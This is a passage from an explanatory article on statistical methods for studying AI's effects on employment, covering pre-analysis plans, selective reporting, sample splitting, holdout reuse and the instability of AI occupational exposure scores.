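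The strongest result has a p-value of 0.004, which would narrowly pass a Bonferroni correction for the ten p-values in the table. But the plan mentioned the group with that result only in a footnote, which said Neumark would "consider" it. He then set aside one of his two measures for that group because the estimates were too imprecise. A plan to "consider" a group leaves a choice for later, even if the author makes that choice honestly.

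The study could not settle the debate, mainly because it had too little data. It used only new data, which removed one source of bias but excluded decades of older figures. In the first year, the minimum wage rose by the same 50 cents in all but seven of the 51 places, which left few differences to compare. For teenagers, the 95% interval implied by the p-value runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 6% for a 10% higher minimum wage, so the failure to find an effect was very weak evidence that there was none.

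Neumark also could not test whether earlier studies had been biased. An old result may fail to appear in new data because the original search was biased, because the result arose by chance without any bias, or because the new data missed a real effect. He expected other researchers' scrutiny of published work to remain important.

### Committing after a first look

Neumark later repeated the approach with Yen in *Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Policies in California and Nationwide*, registering a plan before the release of data on two years of city minimum wage increases. Nationally, they found some evidence of job losses among teenagers but not among high-school dropouts, the reverse of the 2001 pattern. City and federal increases may have different effects, but noise in some of these subgroup results could also explain the reversal.

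In *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes* (Clemens and Strain, 2024), the researchers explored data for 2011 to 2015 before committing to an analysis. In January 2017, they published the models they would run on later releases. Using data up to 2019, they estimated that large minimum wage increases had reduced employment by just over 2.5 percentage points among people with little education and experience. Small increases had no clear effect.

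Clemens and Strain argue that a plan written before any data exist pushes researchers towards short-run effects, although long-run effects usually matter more. It may also take several years for economists to agree on a sound method. Economists studying AI have about four years of figures since ChatGPT's release, which they could use to choose a method and then commit to it for the years ahead.

Their plan allowed a few changes, such as adding average income in each state as a control. They reported estimates with and without these changes, and the two sets were very similar. They acknowledged that no one could have planned for a shock like the Covid-19 pandemic, which began just after the data covered by their plan ended.

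### Do plans reduce selective reporting?

In economics, a researcher can pre-register a study, by entering it in a public registry before the analysis, without writing a detailed plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, tested whether either step reduces these problems. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these articles, 83 reported pre-registered trials, and 44 of those had a plan.

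Brodeur and colleagues compared the number of results just above the cutoff for significance with the number just below it, since an excess just above suggests selection. Pre-registration alone made almost no difference, with the share of these results above the cutoff 2 percentage points lower in pre-registered trials (p = 0.45). Among pre-registered trials, the share was about 10 points lower in those with an analysis plan than in those without one. They estimated that significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as other results in trials with a plan, compared with 2.09 times in pre-registered trials without one.

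This is modest evidence in favour of plans. The ratio for unregistered trials was 1.67, so the apparent benefit of plans comes partly from unusually bad results among pre-registered trials without them. Near the cutoff, trials with plans did not differ significantly from unregistered trials. Researchers also chose whether to write a plan, and more careful researchers may be more likely to write one. Brodeur and colleagues did not include the comparison of plans in their own plan, and they label it exploratory.

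The effect may be weak because many plans leave many of the choices in the analysis unspecified. Ofosu and Posner examined 195 plans that political scientists and economists registered between 2011 and 2016.

| What the plan specified clearly | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| Main explanatory variable | 93% |
| Main outcome | 77% |
| Statistical model | 68% |
| Method for standard errors | 37% |
| Treatment of missing data or dropouts | 25% |
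| Treatment of outliers | 8% |

Data preparation was among the least complete items in the plans, and it may have caused much of the disagreement among the 146 teams that studied DACA. Many plans also contained too many hypotheses to rule out selection. Eight per cent had more than 50 hypotheses, and only 29% of the plans with more than five committed to correcting for multiple tests.

Researchers often departed from their plans without saying so. Ofosu and Posner compared 93 plans with the resulting papers and found that 61% of the papers reported every main hypothesis in the plan. They also found that 18% tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, and most of those papers did not mention this. These were early plans, and practice may have improved since.

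The newest audit, by Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues, covers 317 trials registered between 2015 and 2017, with 5,048 hypotheses. Of those hypotheses, 58% had no available result. Trials with an analysis plan did little better than the rest, at 56%. The overall share rises to 76% if a result has to be in the main text and match the original hypothesis without modification.

Plans restrain researchers only if someone checks papers against them. About a third of the researchers who answered Ofosu and Posner's survey had ever looked up the plan of a paper they were reviewing. Software may make checking easier, and *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for comparing registrations with papers.

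### Objections and replies

A plan can omit the outcome that the technology affects. If a plan covers only employment and firms respond to AI by cutting hours instead of jobs, the main test will show no effect. The analyst can report the fall in hours as exploratory and make hours the main outcome in a plan for the next year's data. For smaller surprises, such as missing records, Political Science Now's *Standard Operating Procedures* describes a proposal for research groups to keep a set of default rules. Only 3% of the plans that Ofosu and Posner examined relied on such rules.

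The technology may also change. Someone who wrote a plan in early 2023 would have had chatbots in mind, not agents that carry out long tasks, and might have chosen an exposure measure that later ranked occupations badly. The analyst can update the plan with dated amendments. The AEA RCT Registry (2025), which the American Economic Association runs for randomised trials, keeps a public log of dated changes to each entry. An amendment is as credible as the original plan if it predates the release of the data it covers. The analyst should still run the original version, as Clemens and Strain did, so that readers can see whether the change mattered.

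*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) reports that about three quarters of pre-registered studies in five fields departed from their plans at least once. It argues that a plan researchers feel free to adjust does not control the false-positive rate, even in a study where they change nothing. This reasoning, which also underlies the garden of forking paths, is correct for changes that depend on the results, but it does not apply to rules written in advance, such as "if a month of data is missing, drop that month from every year".

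Many economists worry most that plans will make researchers miss discoveries. Olken, and Coffman and Niederle, have pointed out what is lost when researchers ignore patterns they did not expect. In Ofosu and Posner's survey, 15% of researchers said that having a plan had prevented surprise findings "quite a bit". That figure may be too low, because 81% of respondents had registered a plan, and people who dislike plans may not have replied. Researchers can address much of this worry by labelling unplanned analyses as exploratory, provided that editors accept such results.

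Coffman and Niederle also argued in 2015 that plans have limited benefits, especially where other researchers can repeat the study. This argument is good for laboratory experiments, where a second team can catch a false finding within months, but much weaker for national employment figures, because nobody can repeat the period since 2022 in the US economy.

Plans also take time to write. Most researchers in the survey spent at least a week on one, and about a quarter spent more than a month, though 64% thought the time was worth it. Some feared that rivals would copy their ideas, but a plan can be publicly dated but kept private until the study ends. Hoces de la Guardia (2025), in *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics*, kept the plan for the new audit private because the researchers under study could have read it.

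### A plan for AI and employment

The AEA's registry accepts only randomised trials, but economists can register an observational study of AI and employment in a general archive such as the Open Science Framework. The AI company Anthropic has moved towards registering analyses in advance by setting its method for tracking employment before clear effects appear.

The plan below is an invented example for figures that do not exist yet.

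| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Date | Registered on 31 December 2026, with the code and exposure scores attached |
| Hypothesis | From 2026 to 2027, employment at ages 22–25 falls in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed |
| Data | Monthly files of the US Current Population Survey, as first released |
| Outcome | Number of employed people aged 22–25, averaged over the months of each year |
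| Groups | Rank occupations by the attached scores. Compare the top and bottom of the ranking, each containing a quarter of workers aged 22–25 in 2025 |
| Main estimate | Percentage change in the most exposed group minus percentage change in the least exposed, then subtract the average of the same figure for the four yearly changes from 2015 to 2019 |
| Controls | None in the main estimate |
| Test | One two-sided test at the 5% level, run once, after the December 2027 file is out. Calculate the standard error by resampling whole families of related occupations, with all their years together |
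| Exclusions | People with no recorded occupation. Drop no occupation for its size or its results |
| Problems | If a month is missing, drop that month from every year. If occupation codes change, use the agency's conversion table |
| Conclusions | "Fall" if the 95% interval is entirely below zero, and "rise" if it is entirely above. "No fall as large as 7 points" if it includes zero but not −7 or anything lower. Otherwise "inconclusive" |
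| Checks for other causes | Repeat for ages 41–50. Repeat across all occupations with a control for remote work |
| Amendments | Dated, and only before the release of the January 2027 file. Label any later analysis exploratory |

The main estimate subtracts the average change from 2015 to 2019 to allow for a pre-trend. Running a single test avoids the extra false positives that monthly testing would produce. If the standard error turns out to be 3 points, the chances of each conclusion are as follows.

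| True effect | "Fall" | "No fall as large as 7 points" | "Inconclusive" | "Rise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 62% | 33% | 2.5% |
| −2 points | 10% | 38% | 52% | under 1% |
| −7 points | 65% | 2.5% | 33% | under 1% |

The middle row shows that one year of data will probably not be enough for an analyst who expects AI to reduce employment by about 2 points a year. The plan could add a second test after the 2029 figures are published and use a 2.5% significance level for each. As Brodeur and colleagues note, the analyst could also use a one-sided test, because the plan states the direction of the effect. The chance of detecting a 7-point fall would then rise from 65% to 75%, but the analyst could not report a rise in employment as a finding, however large.

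A "fall" could still have a cause other than AI, such as a rise in interest rates in 2027. The check on ages 41 to 50 helps somewhat to distinguish the two, because higher interest rates might reduce employment at all ages, while AI that replaces only junior tasks should mainly affect younger workers. AI that also replaces experienced workers would look more like a rise in interest rates, so the analyst should also write down in advance which pattern each explanation predicts.

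## Testing a finding on data not used to find it

Even a good plan limits economists to the effects they thought of before seeing the figures. Another safeguard, which lets them look first, is to divide the data in two, search one part freely, choose a few findings, and test each once on the other part. Statisticians call this second part held-out data.

Suppose an analyst randomly puts half the people in a survey into each part and searches 20 independent metrics, none of which AI has affected. On average, one metric will be significant at the 5% level in the first half. Luck in the first half gives it no advantage in the second, where it again has a 5% chance of being significant. Each metric therefore passes both tests with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that any of the 20 does is

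1 − (1 − 0.0025)^20 = 4.9%

The equivalent figure for testing all 20 once on the undivided data was 64%.

The analyst has to correct for the number of tests run in the second half of the data, but not for the number run in the first. An analyst could run all 2,160 specifications from the earlier table on the first half, carry only the most convincing one forward, and still have only a 5% chance of a false positive in the second half. If the analyst instead tests 100 metrics on the first half and carries forward every one that passes, about five will pass by chance. Without a correction for the number carried forward, there is a 22% chance that at least one metric passes in both halves by chance.

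### The cost in statistical power

A real effect that a test on the full sample would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors from zero. Halving the sample makes the standard error √2 times as large, so in each half the effect is only 1.98 standard errors from zero. That is almost exactly at the cutoff of 1.96, so a test on each half detects the effect about 51% of the time. The effect has to pass both tests, which happens 26% of the time.

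| Method for 20 metrics, one with a real effect | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction on the full sample | 41% |
| Split, with a two-sided test in each half | 26% |
| Split, with a one-sided test in the second half | 32% |

All three methods have the same 4.9% chance of a false positive when none of the metrics has a real effect. The one-sided test is valid because the first half of the data already determined which direction to test in the second half.

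Splitting performs worse than Bonferroni here because the final test uses only half of the data. David Cox studied a similar case in 1975, which *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) re-examines. Only one of several groups has an effect, and the analyst picks the group with the largest average in the first part of the data and tests it on the rest. With ten groups and an effect four standard errors from zero, splitting finds and confirms the right group at the 1% level 64% of the time if the search uses 40% of the data, and just over half of the time if it uses 20% or 60%. An exact test on all the data succeeds 82% of the time.

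An analyst who can list every test in advance should therefore usually correct for them on the full sample. Some choices based on the data may not need a split either. *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* (2026) uses a formal test to choose between difference-in-differences specifications. In its simulations, using the same data for the choice and the estimate did not produce too many false positives, and splitting the data usually made the estimates less precise. But that procedure follows a fixed rule, unlike an economist who thinks of new age groups along the way.

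### When splitting beats a plan

Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, propose that a third party hold back half of a dataset. The researchers develop their analysis on the other half and revise it after seminars and peer review. Once a journal has accepted the paper, the researchers run the agreed tests on the held-out half and publish those results. The editor cannot reject the paper for a null result, because the journal accepts it before anyone has seen the results.

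They compared splitting the data with using a pre-analysis plan in a setting where a treatment could affect 100 outcomes but really affects only one, by 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers with a plan list ten outcomes in advance and test them on the full sample. Researchers who split the data test all 100 outcomes in the first half and retest the significant ones in the second half. Both groups use a Bonferroni correction in the final test.

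| Chance that the plan lists the affected outcome | Sample size above which splitting has more power |
|---|---|
| 25% | 700 people |
| 50% | 1,500 people |
| 75% | 2,300 people |

With 3,000 people, the plan almost always detects the effect if the outcome is on its list, so its power is roughly the chance that the researchers thought of that outcome. By Fafchamps and Labonne's formula, splitting the sample detects the effect about 87% of the time, so it is better unless the researchers were almost sure they would list the right outcome. For an effect half as large, splitting needs at least 10,000 people to reach 80% power, and Fafchamps and Labonne advise against it when data are scarce or expensive.

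Researchers can also combine the two methods. Anderson and Magruder studied such hybrids in *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries* (2017). For example, an analyst could register youth employment as the main test, run on the full sample at the 2.5% level. The analyst could then search all other metrics in one half of the sample and test the findings in the other half, dividing another 2.5% among those tests. The total chance of a false positive is still at most 5%, and a main test that would have 80% power at the 5% level still has 71%.

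Researchers can also gain power by running tests in sequence, examining detailed outcomes only if a broader, more powerful test succeeds. Anderson and Magruder (2022), in *Highly Powered Analysis Plans*, found that this approach changed the conclusions of an earlier study of community development.

Fafchamps and Labonne acknowledge that the method, like a plan, is not yet credible for public data such as the Current Population Survey. It could work for payroll records if the company that owns them released only a random half at first.

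### Different splits, different answers

Cox also pointed out that two people who split the same data at random can reach different conclusions. This happened often in Vovk's simulations, especially when the effect was moderate. Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, show that it also happens in published economics. In one example, a standard method used random splits to decide which of 48 characteristics helped predict party officials' support for 390 candidates in Sierra Leone. The two most common results were 14 characteristics and none, each in more than a fifth of the splits.

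An analyst who dislikes the result from one split can draw a new one, so the split is another researcher degree of freedom. Having a third party make the split prevents this. Ritzwoller and Romano average the results of many splits and stop once repeating the whole procedure would probably give nearly the same answer. Vovk averages e-values, which measure how much better the second part of the data fits the effect estimated from the first part than it fits no effect. An average of e-values is still a valid e-value, but an average of p-values from different splits must be doubled to be valid.

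Averaging over splits works only if a computer can repeat the entire search from scratch for each split. An economist who chose an age group after studying a chart of one half of the data will still remember that chart when searching the other half.

### Why held-out data wear out

The 5% error rate applies to the first use of the held-out data. If the first finding fails there, the analyst may test another on the same data. After ten independent tests with no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. The problem is worse if the analyst uses each result to choose the next test, because the choices then start to fit chance patterns in the held-out data. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes machine-learning competitions in which teams adjust their models after every score, so their scores keep rising while true accuracy does not.

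Using held-out data even once to choose variables can make a model look more accurate than it is when the same data are used to test it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed this with a simulated dataset split into two halves, one of them held out. Each half had 10,000 records, with 10,000 variables and a label of +1 or −1, all random. The analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard error from zero in each. About 500 variables will pass this check by chance. In the held-out half, one such variable predicts the label correctly about 50.6% of the time, and a model combining 500 of them appeared to be more than 63% accurate, although its true accuracy was 50%.

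To make reuse safe, Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm, Thresholdout, between the analyst and the held-out data.

1. The analyst explores the first part freely and submits a question whose answer is an average between 0 and 1, such as the accuracy of a model.
2. The algorithm calculates the answer in both parts.
3. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the answer from the first part. It adds a little random noise to the threshold so that the analyst cannot work out exactly where the held-out answer lies.
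4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single record, so the analyst learns very little about the quirks of the held-out data. The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen distance of the true value for the whole population, even if each question depended on earlier answers. In the simulation with random labels, the algorithm prevented the false 63%. When 20 variables were related to the label, the analyst could still build a good model.

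According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions a dataset can support grows with the square of its size under this method, but only in proportion to its size if the analyst reuses the data carelessly. But the proof's formula requires about 55 million held-out records for 100 answers to all be within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability, given a budget of ten corrections. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment.

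The proof also requires independent records, and 10,000 programmers in the same software slump are not independent. Someone also has to keep the held-out data secret, which is impossible for published employment figures. There is no record of how often researchers have used these figures, although *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) shows that such reuse adds false positives.

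It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *OpenML*, a review of ten years of shared machine-learning datasets, warns that reuse might have this effect but reports no known documented case. That is only mildly reassuring for economists, because machine-learning test sets often contain thousands of separate examples, while a national employment series describes a single economy.

### Shared shocks reach both halves

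A random split protects against luck in who happened to be in the survey. But an estimate from one half of a national survey has other parts:

estimate in one half = effect of AI + other shocks to the economy + sampling error in that half

Only the sampling error differs between the halves. If higher interest rates caused the whole 7-point gap in the regional example, they caused it in both halves. In a survey large enough to give a standard error of 1 point overall and 1.4 points in each half, the gap will be significant in both halves more than 99% of the time.

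Ordinary drift in the gap can also pass a split-sample test. If AI has no effect but unrelated shocks move the gap with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 27% of such economies will show a significant gap in both halves of the data. Without the shocks, the figure would be 0.25%. Fafchamps and Labonne acknowledge in a footnote that splitting the sample addresses sampling variation but not errors in the equation itself.

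Analysts can reduce the problem by keeping related people in the same part of the data. Fafchamps and Labonne assign whole clusters to one part or the other, and *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* suggests splitting by region when people in a region share the same influences. In a study of occupations, all programmers and other software workers would go into the same part, so a software slump could not both produce the finding and confirm it. Splitting by cluster further reduces statistical power. With clusters of 20 people who are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), Fafchamps and Labonne need about 5,000 people to get the power that 3,000 unrelated people would give. National interest rates would still affect both parts, however one country's workers are divided.

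### Which unseen data to use

*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* describes a scale from repeating a test on new data, to testing the same claim in other circumstances, to using methods that would not share the same bias. Testing on a random half of the data is at the weak end, because that half is new only in the narrowest sense. The table ranks the main options for testing a claim about AI and US employment from weakest to strongest, though the order is a matter of judgement.

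| Unseen data | What it can expose | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random half of the same survey | Luck in who was sampled | Every shock to the economy |
| Independent dataset for the same months | The same, plus faults in one survey's coverage or coding | Every shock to the economy |
| Other regions of the US | Local shocks | National shocks, such as interest rates |
| Other countries | National shocks | Global shocks and similar policies |
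| Months not yet published | Chance patterns in the past data, and causes that later reverse | Shocks that persist |

An independent dataset is one of the weaker tests of a finding because it describes the same economy. It can show that employment really fell, but not why.

Other countries provide a stronger test, but many central banks raised interest rates at about the same time in 2022 and 2023. A similar pattern abroad could therefore still reflect interest rates rather than AI. Failing to find the pattern abroad is also hard to interpret, because a real American effect could be absent where firms adopted AI later or labour laws slowed layoffs. The most useful comparisons would be with countries where AI adoption was similar but interest rates moved differently.

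An analyst who tests a finding on future months can use all the existing data for the search, which no split allows. If the full sample gives 80% power to detect an effect, the search keeps that power at the discovery stage. Waiting for new figures also makes the test credible when the data are public, though one year of new figures may give it little power. The analyst should save the data vintage used for the search, because agencies sometimes revise old months when they publish new ones.

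Data from new months are still not independent of data from old ones. Suppose chance alone has produced a gap of −7 points, and 95% of any gap carries over from each month to the next. A year later the expected gap is still −3.8 points, and the expected average over the 12 new months is −5.1. An analyst who tests that average against zero may report that new data have confirmed the finding, when the average mostly reflects the old gap slowly fading. It is better to test whether the gap has widened since the search ended, as the invented plan for 2027 does by comparing changes. A chance gap should shrink on average, while a growing effect of AI should widen the gap. Later data on the Stanford payroll finding about young workers, covered below, can be read this way.

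A test for widening can miss a real effect that has already stopped growing. It also cannot rule out a confounder that keeps growing along with AI use. Future data are most informative about causes when the competing explanations predict different things. If interest rates fall for two years and the gap keeps widening, rates become a much less likely explanation. If the gap closes as rates fall, that would count against AI as the cause.

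## How exposure measures and statistical power shape findings on AI and employment

No official statistic records how much of each job AI now does, so which workers count as affected depends on the choice of exposure measure. Studies of the whole workforce also have limited statistical power, because AI still saves only a small share of working time.

### How the scores are built

Felten, Raj and Seamans built a popular measure of occupations' exposure to AI. They surveyed about 2,000 online gig workers on how closely various AI applications relate to each human ability in the O*NET database, according to Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs*. An occupation scores highly if it relies on abilities that AI applications relate to. Genetic counsellors and financial examiners rank near the top, and dancers rank near the bottom.

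Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock rated tasks instead. Their main score is

(tasks a language model alone could halve in time + 0.5 × tasks that also need other software) ÷ all tasks

Suppose an occupation has ten tasks. A language model alone could halve the time for four of them, and could do so for another four if someone built extra software. The occupation's exposure score is (4 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 = 0.6. People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks, and many later studies use GPT-4's ratings.

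Other scores use records of what people do with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, start from the Eloundou ratings but count only tasks that appear often enough in work-related Claude use. They give full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a person. Microsoft based its score on roughly 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant in September 2024.

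The scores rank jobs differently because some measure what a language model could do and others measure what people use one for. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Language models could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, while the Claude score covers only 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory also found that 97% of the tasks they observed were ones a language model could speed up, while Brookings found little correlation between exposure and Claude use. These findings can both be true because people use Claude almost entirely for feasible tasks, but only for a minority of them.

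Michael Webb's score differs even more, because it measures how much the text of AI patents overlaps with descriptions of job tasks. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combined several scores into one corrected score. Scores from two language models correlated with it at 0.96, and Webb's correlated at 0.07. A combined score will resemble whichever kind of score makes up most of it, so the low correlation doesn't prove that Webb's score is wrong.

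### Changing the model that rates the tasks

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the Eloundou instructions and the same tasks to three newer language models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports that the models agreed on only 57 to 73% of the task labels, and that average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference.

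Yin, Vu and Persico then ran the same difference-in-differences analysis with each model's scores. In data on individuals, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. In data on counties, the estimate ranged from significantly negative to positive but not significant, depending on the model.

A difference in average exposure can't by itself reverse the sign of the estimate. If one model rates every occupation 0.2 higher than another, the gaps between occupations are the same and so is the estimate. If every gap is twice as large, the estimate halves but keeps its sign and p-value. The sign can change only if the models rank occupations differently or differ in the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

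The reversal is also weaker than it may sound. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin's article for the general public, reports that higher exposure predicted employment losses under one model and gains under another, but does not mention that the gains were not statistically significant.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, measured how much the choice of language model affects different outcomes. Nine models rated 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupation groups. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, but the models agreed much more about the order of jobs, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. The team therefore used ranks, and repeated each analysis with all nine sets of ratings.

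| Change in more exposed British jobs since 2022, relative to others | Result across the nine models | Share of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of model |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Negative with all nine | About 5% |
| New job adverts | Negative with all nine | 92% |
| New job adverts, allowing for remote work | Significantly positive with seven, slightly negative with two | 98% |

The choice of model matters most for job adverts because those data have very little sampling error. A researcher with a huge dataset and one set of ratings could therefore report a very narrow confidence interval that omits nearly all of the uncertainty.

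The table also shows that agreement among models is not evidence that AI caused a change. In all nine, pay for jobs three quarters of the way up the exposure ranking fell by about 2% relative to pay for jobs a quarter of the way up, but that decline began before ChatGPT. All nine also showed a fall in job adverts, until the team let demand for jobs that people can do from home follow its own path. Controlling for remote work changed the result more than switching among the nine models did.

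Some of the instability may come from the Eloundou instructions rather than from language models in general. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* instead instructed three models to rate how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by trial and reward, and their scores had correlations of about 0.97. But Henseke and colleagues point out that comparing models can't reveal an error they all make.

### Changing whose conversations count

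Scores based on usage can also mislead because the users of one AI product are not a representative sample of workers. Yin and Ogut, in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of conversations with Claude's consumer version and 52% of use by businesses that connect their software to it. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations.

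Yin and Ogut compared ten exposure scores based on different sources of usage data, keeping the controls, method and 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024 the same. All ten estimates of the change in employment after 2022 were negative, and the largest decline was 1.9 times the smallest. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the first release of Claude consumer data and 0.22 points using the latest.

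They also rebuilt Anthropic's score using consumer conversations alone and business use alone. The consumer version gave significantly negative estimates in all three data releases that allowed the comparison, while the business version gave positive estimates that were not significant. They attribute this to differences in the two groups' occupations, but the groups also use Claude differently. Brookings reports that businesses automated 77% of the tasks they gave Claude through this route, while about half of chatbot use was to assist a person. The difference in estimates could therefore partly reflect how each group uses Claude.

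Yin and Ogut then reweighted the scores by each occupation's share of employment instead of its share of conversations. They also replaced the outcome with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. The table shows the percentage-point change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

| Source of usage data | Employment after 2022 | Projected job growth, 2024–34 |
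|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's score | −0.14 | −0.70 |
| Anthropic's score, reweighted | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.38 |
| Copilot | −0.19 | −1.50 |
| Copilot, reweighted | −0.11 | not given |
| ChatGPT | not available | +1.74 |
| Workers' own reports of AI use | not available | +1.67 |

Massenkoff and McCrory cited the link between their score and the official projections as partial validation. The last column weakens that validation because the sign of the link depends on whose AI use an analyst counts. Reweighting also replaces statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries with customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers as the jobs that look most at risk.

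There are two reasons for caution about these results. Yin and Ogut's version of the score cannot match Anthropic's published one exactly, because customer service representatives rise 145 places after reweighting but are already second in the published ranking. Their standard errors also treat each state as a unit, although exposure varies by occupation, so their tests may find too many significant effects. Whatever the standard errors, the comparison between scores shows that the estimate depends on the source of usage data.

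### Five scores in one study

Eckhardt and Goldschlag ranked workers by five exposure scores. By one of these, the Felten score, unemployment rose 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were not leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations more often than before. In August 2025, the same month the study appeared, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published a report suggesting that AI might already be displacing workers, according to CFO Brew (2025).

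Most results were similar with all five scores, but two scores showed a small, statistically significant rise in unemployment among exposed workers relative to others. The rise was about 0.2 percentage points with GPT-4's version of the Eloundou score and 0.3 percentage points with a score by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang. If the five scores gave independent tests and AI had no effect, the chance of at least two significant results would be about 2%. But the tests were far from independent. Both scores came from OpenAI models following similar instructions, so the two results are closer to one finding than to two.

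Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked for any visible sign of AI in their charts. They call this a low bar, but it is hard for a small effect to clear, since few people could see a difference of 0.2 percentage points in a chart of monthly unemployment rates. Their results are therefore good evidence against a large rise in unemployment by early 2025, but weak evidence against a small one.

### Which results survive another specification

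Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, report a larger set of checks on more recent data. They split about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 99,157 smaller ones and had three language models rate what AI could do at four stages, from before chatbots to the arrival of AI agents. They then compared the rise in each occupation's score with the change in its employment between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, using data from the Current Population Survey.

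The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in exposure, with standard errors in brackets. The placebo column applies the same three-year comparison to periods that ended before ChatGPT's release. The last column instead follows each occupation from quarter to quarter as AI advances.

| Outcome | Main estimate | Placebo years | Quarter-to-quarter method |
|---|---|---|---|
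| Employment, all ages | −1.9% (1.5) | +0.5% (1.3) | −0.6% (1.4) |
| Employment, under 30 | −8.2% (1.9) | −0.7% (2.1) | −5.1% (2.1) |
| Average hourly earnings | +1.9% (0.8) | +0.7% (0.6) | −0.1% (0.7) |
| Unemployment rate, graduates | +0.55 points (0.20) | zero or negative | +0.42 points (0.23) |

The earnings result is the least robust. It also loses significance if the analyst adds industry controls or weights all occupations equally. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, also found that earnings rose in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Dominski and colleagues suggest that earnings could have risen without AI raising anyone's pay, because the workers in exposed occupations became older and more educated. Similar workers earned about the same as before.

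Dominski and colleagues reported five outcomes for each of three age groups and two education groups, or 25 estimates. Nine are significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.25 expected by chance. Three remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 25 tests: employment fell among workers under 30 and among those without a degree, and part-time work became less common at ages 30 to 49. The rise in graduate unemployment is not significant after the correction, but it could still be real. It does not contradict Fairlie and Wu's finding of no significant rise among recent graduates, because it covers graduates of all ages.

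The fall in employment among people under 30 is therefore unlikely to be pure sampling error, but its size depends on the dates compared. Three-year comparisons ending in 2025 give a fall of 3 to 5%, and only those ending in the first half of 2026 give about 8%. Remote work could also explain part of the fall. When Dominski and colleagues controlled for how common remote work was in each occupation and how that had changed, the estimate shrank by up to half.

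About two fifths of the estimate comes from occupations with below-average increases in exposure, such as nursing, where the number of young workers held steady or grew. A hiring boom in health care would push the estimate in the same direction as AI replacing office workers. Customer service representatives contribute about a quarter of the estimate, while computer and mathematical occupations, whose exposure rose the most, contribute only 2%.

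The result for all ages shows how a real effect in one group can go undetected in the total. People under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs, so a fall of 8.2% among them would lower total employment by about 2%, close to the estimate of −1.9%. With a standard error of 1.45 points, the test would detect a true effect of that size only about 29% of the time. The most and least exposed quarters of occupations differ by about 2.6 standard deviations, so the confidence interval for the gap between them runs from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 2%. The result is not statistically significant, but it does not show that employment was unchanged.

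### The Budget Lab's tracker

Some researchers repeat the same analysis at regular intervals, which limits their freedom to choose a new outcome each time. The best-known example is the tracker run by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University. Its first report, written with Brookings, checked whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast and whether a growing share of the unemployed came from occupations exposed to AI. The mix was changing slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. The share of the unemployed who came from exposed occupations was not growing.

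The report compares its method to a test that would miss a small fire on the stove but notice a house burning down. The Lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Anthropic's early-warning method

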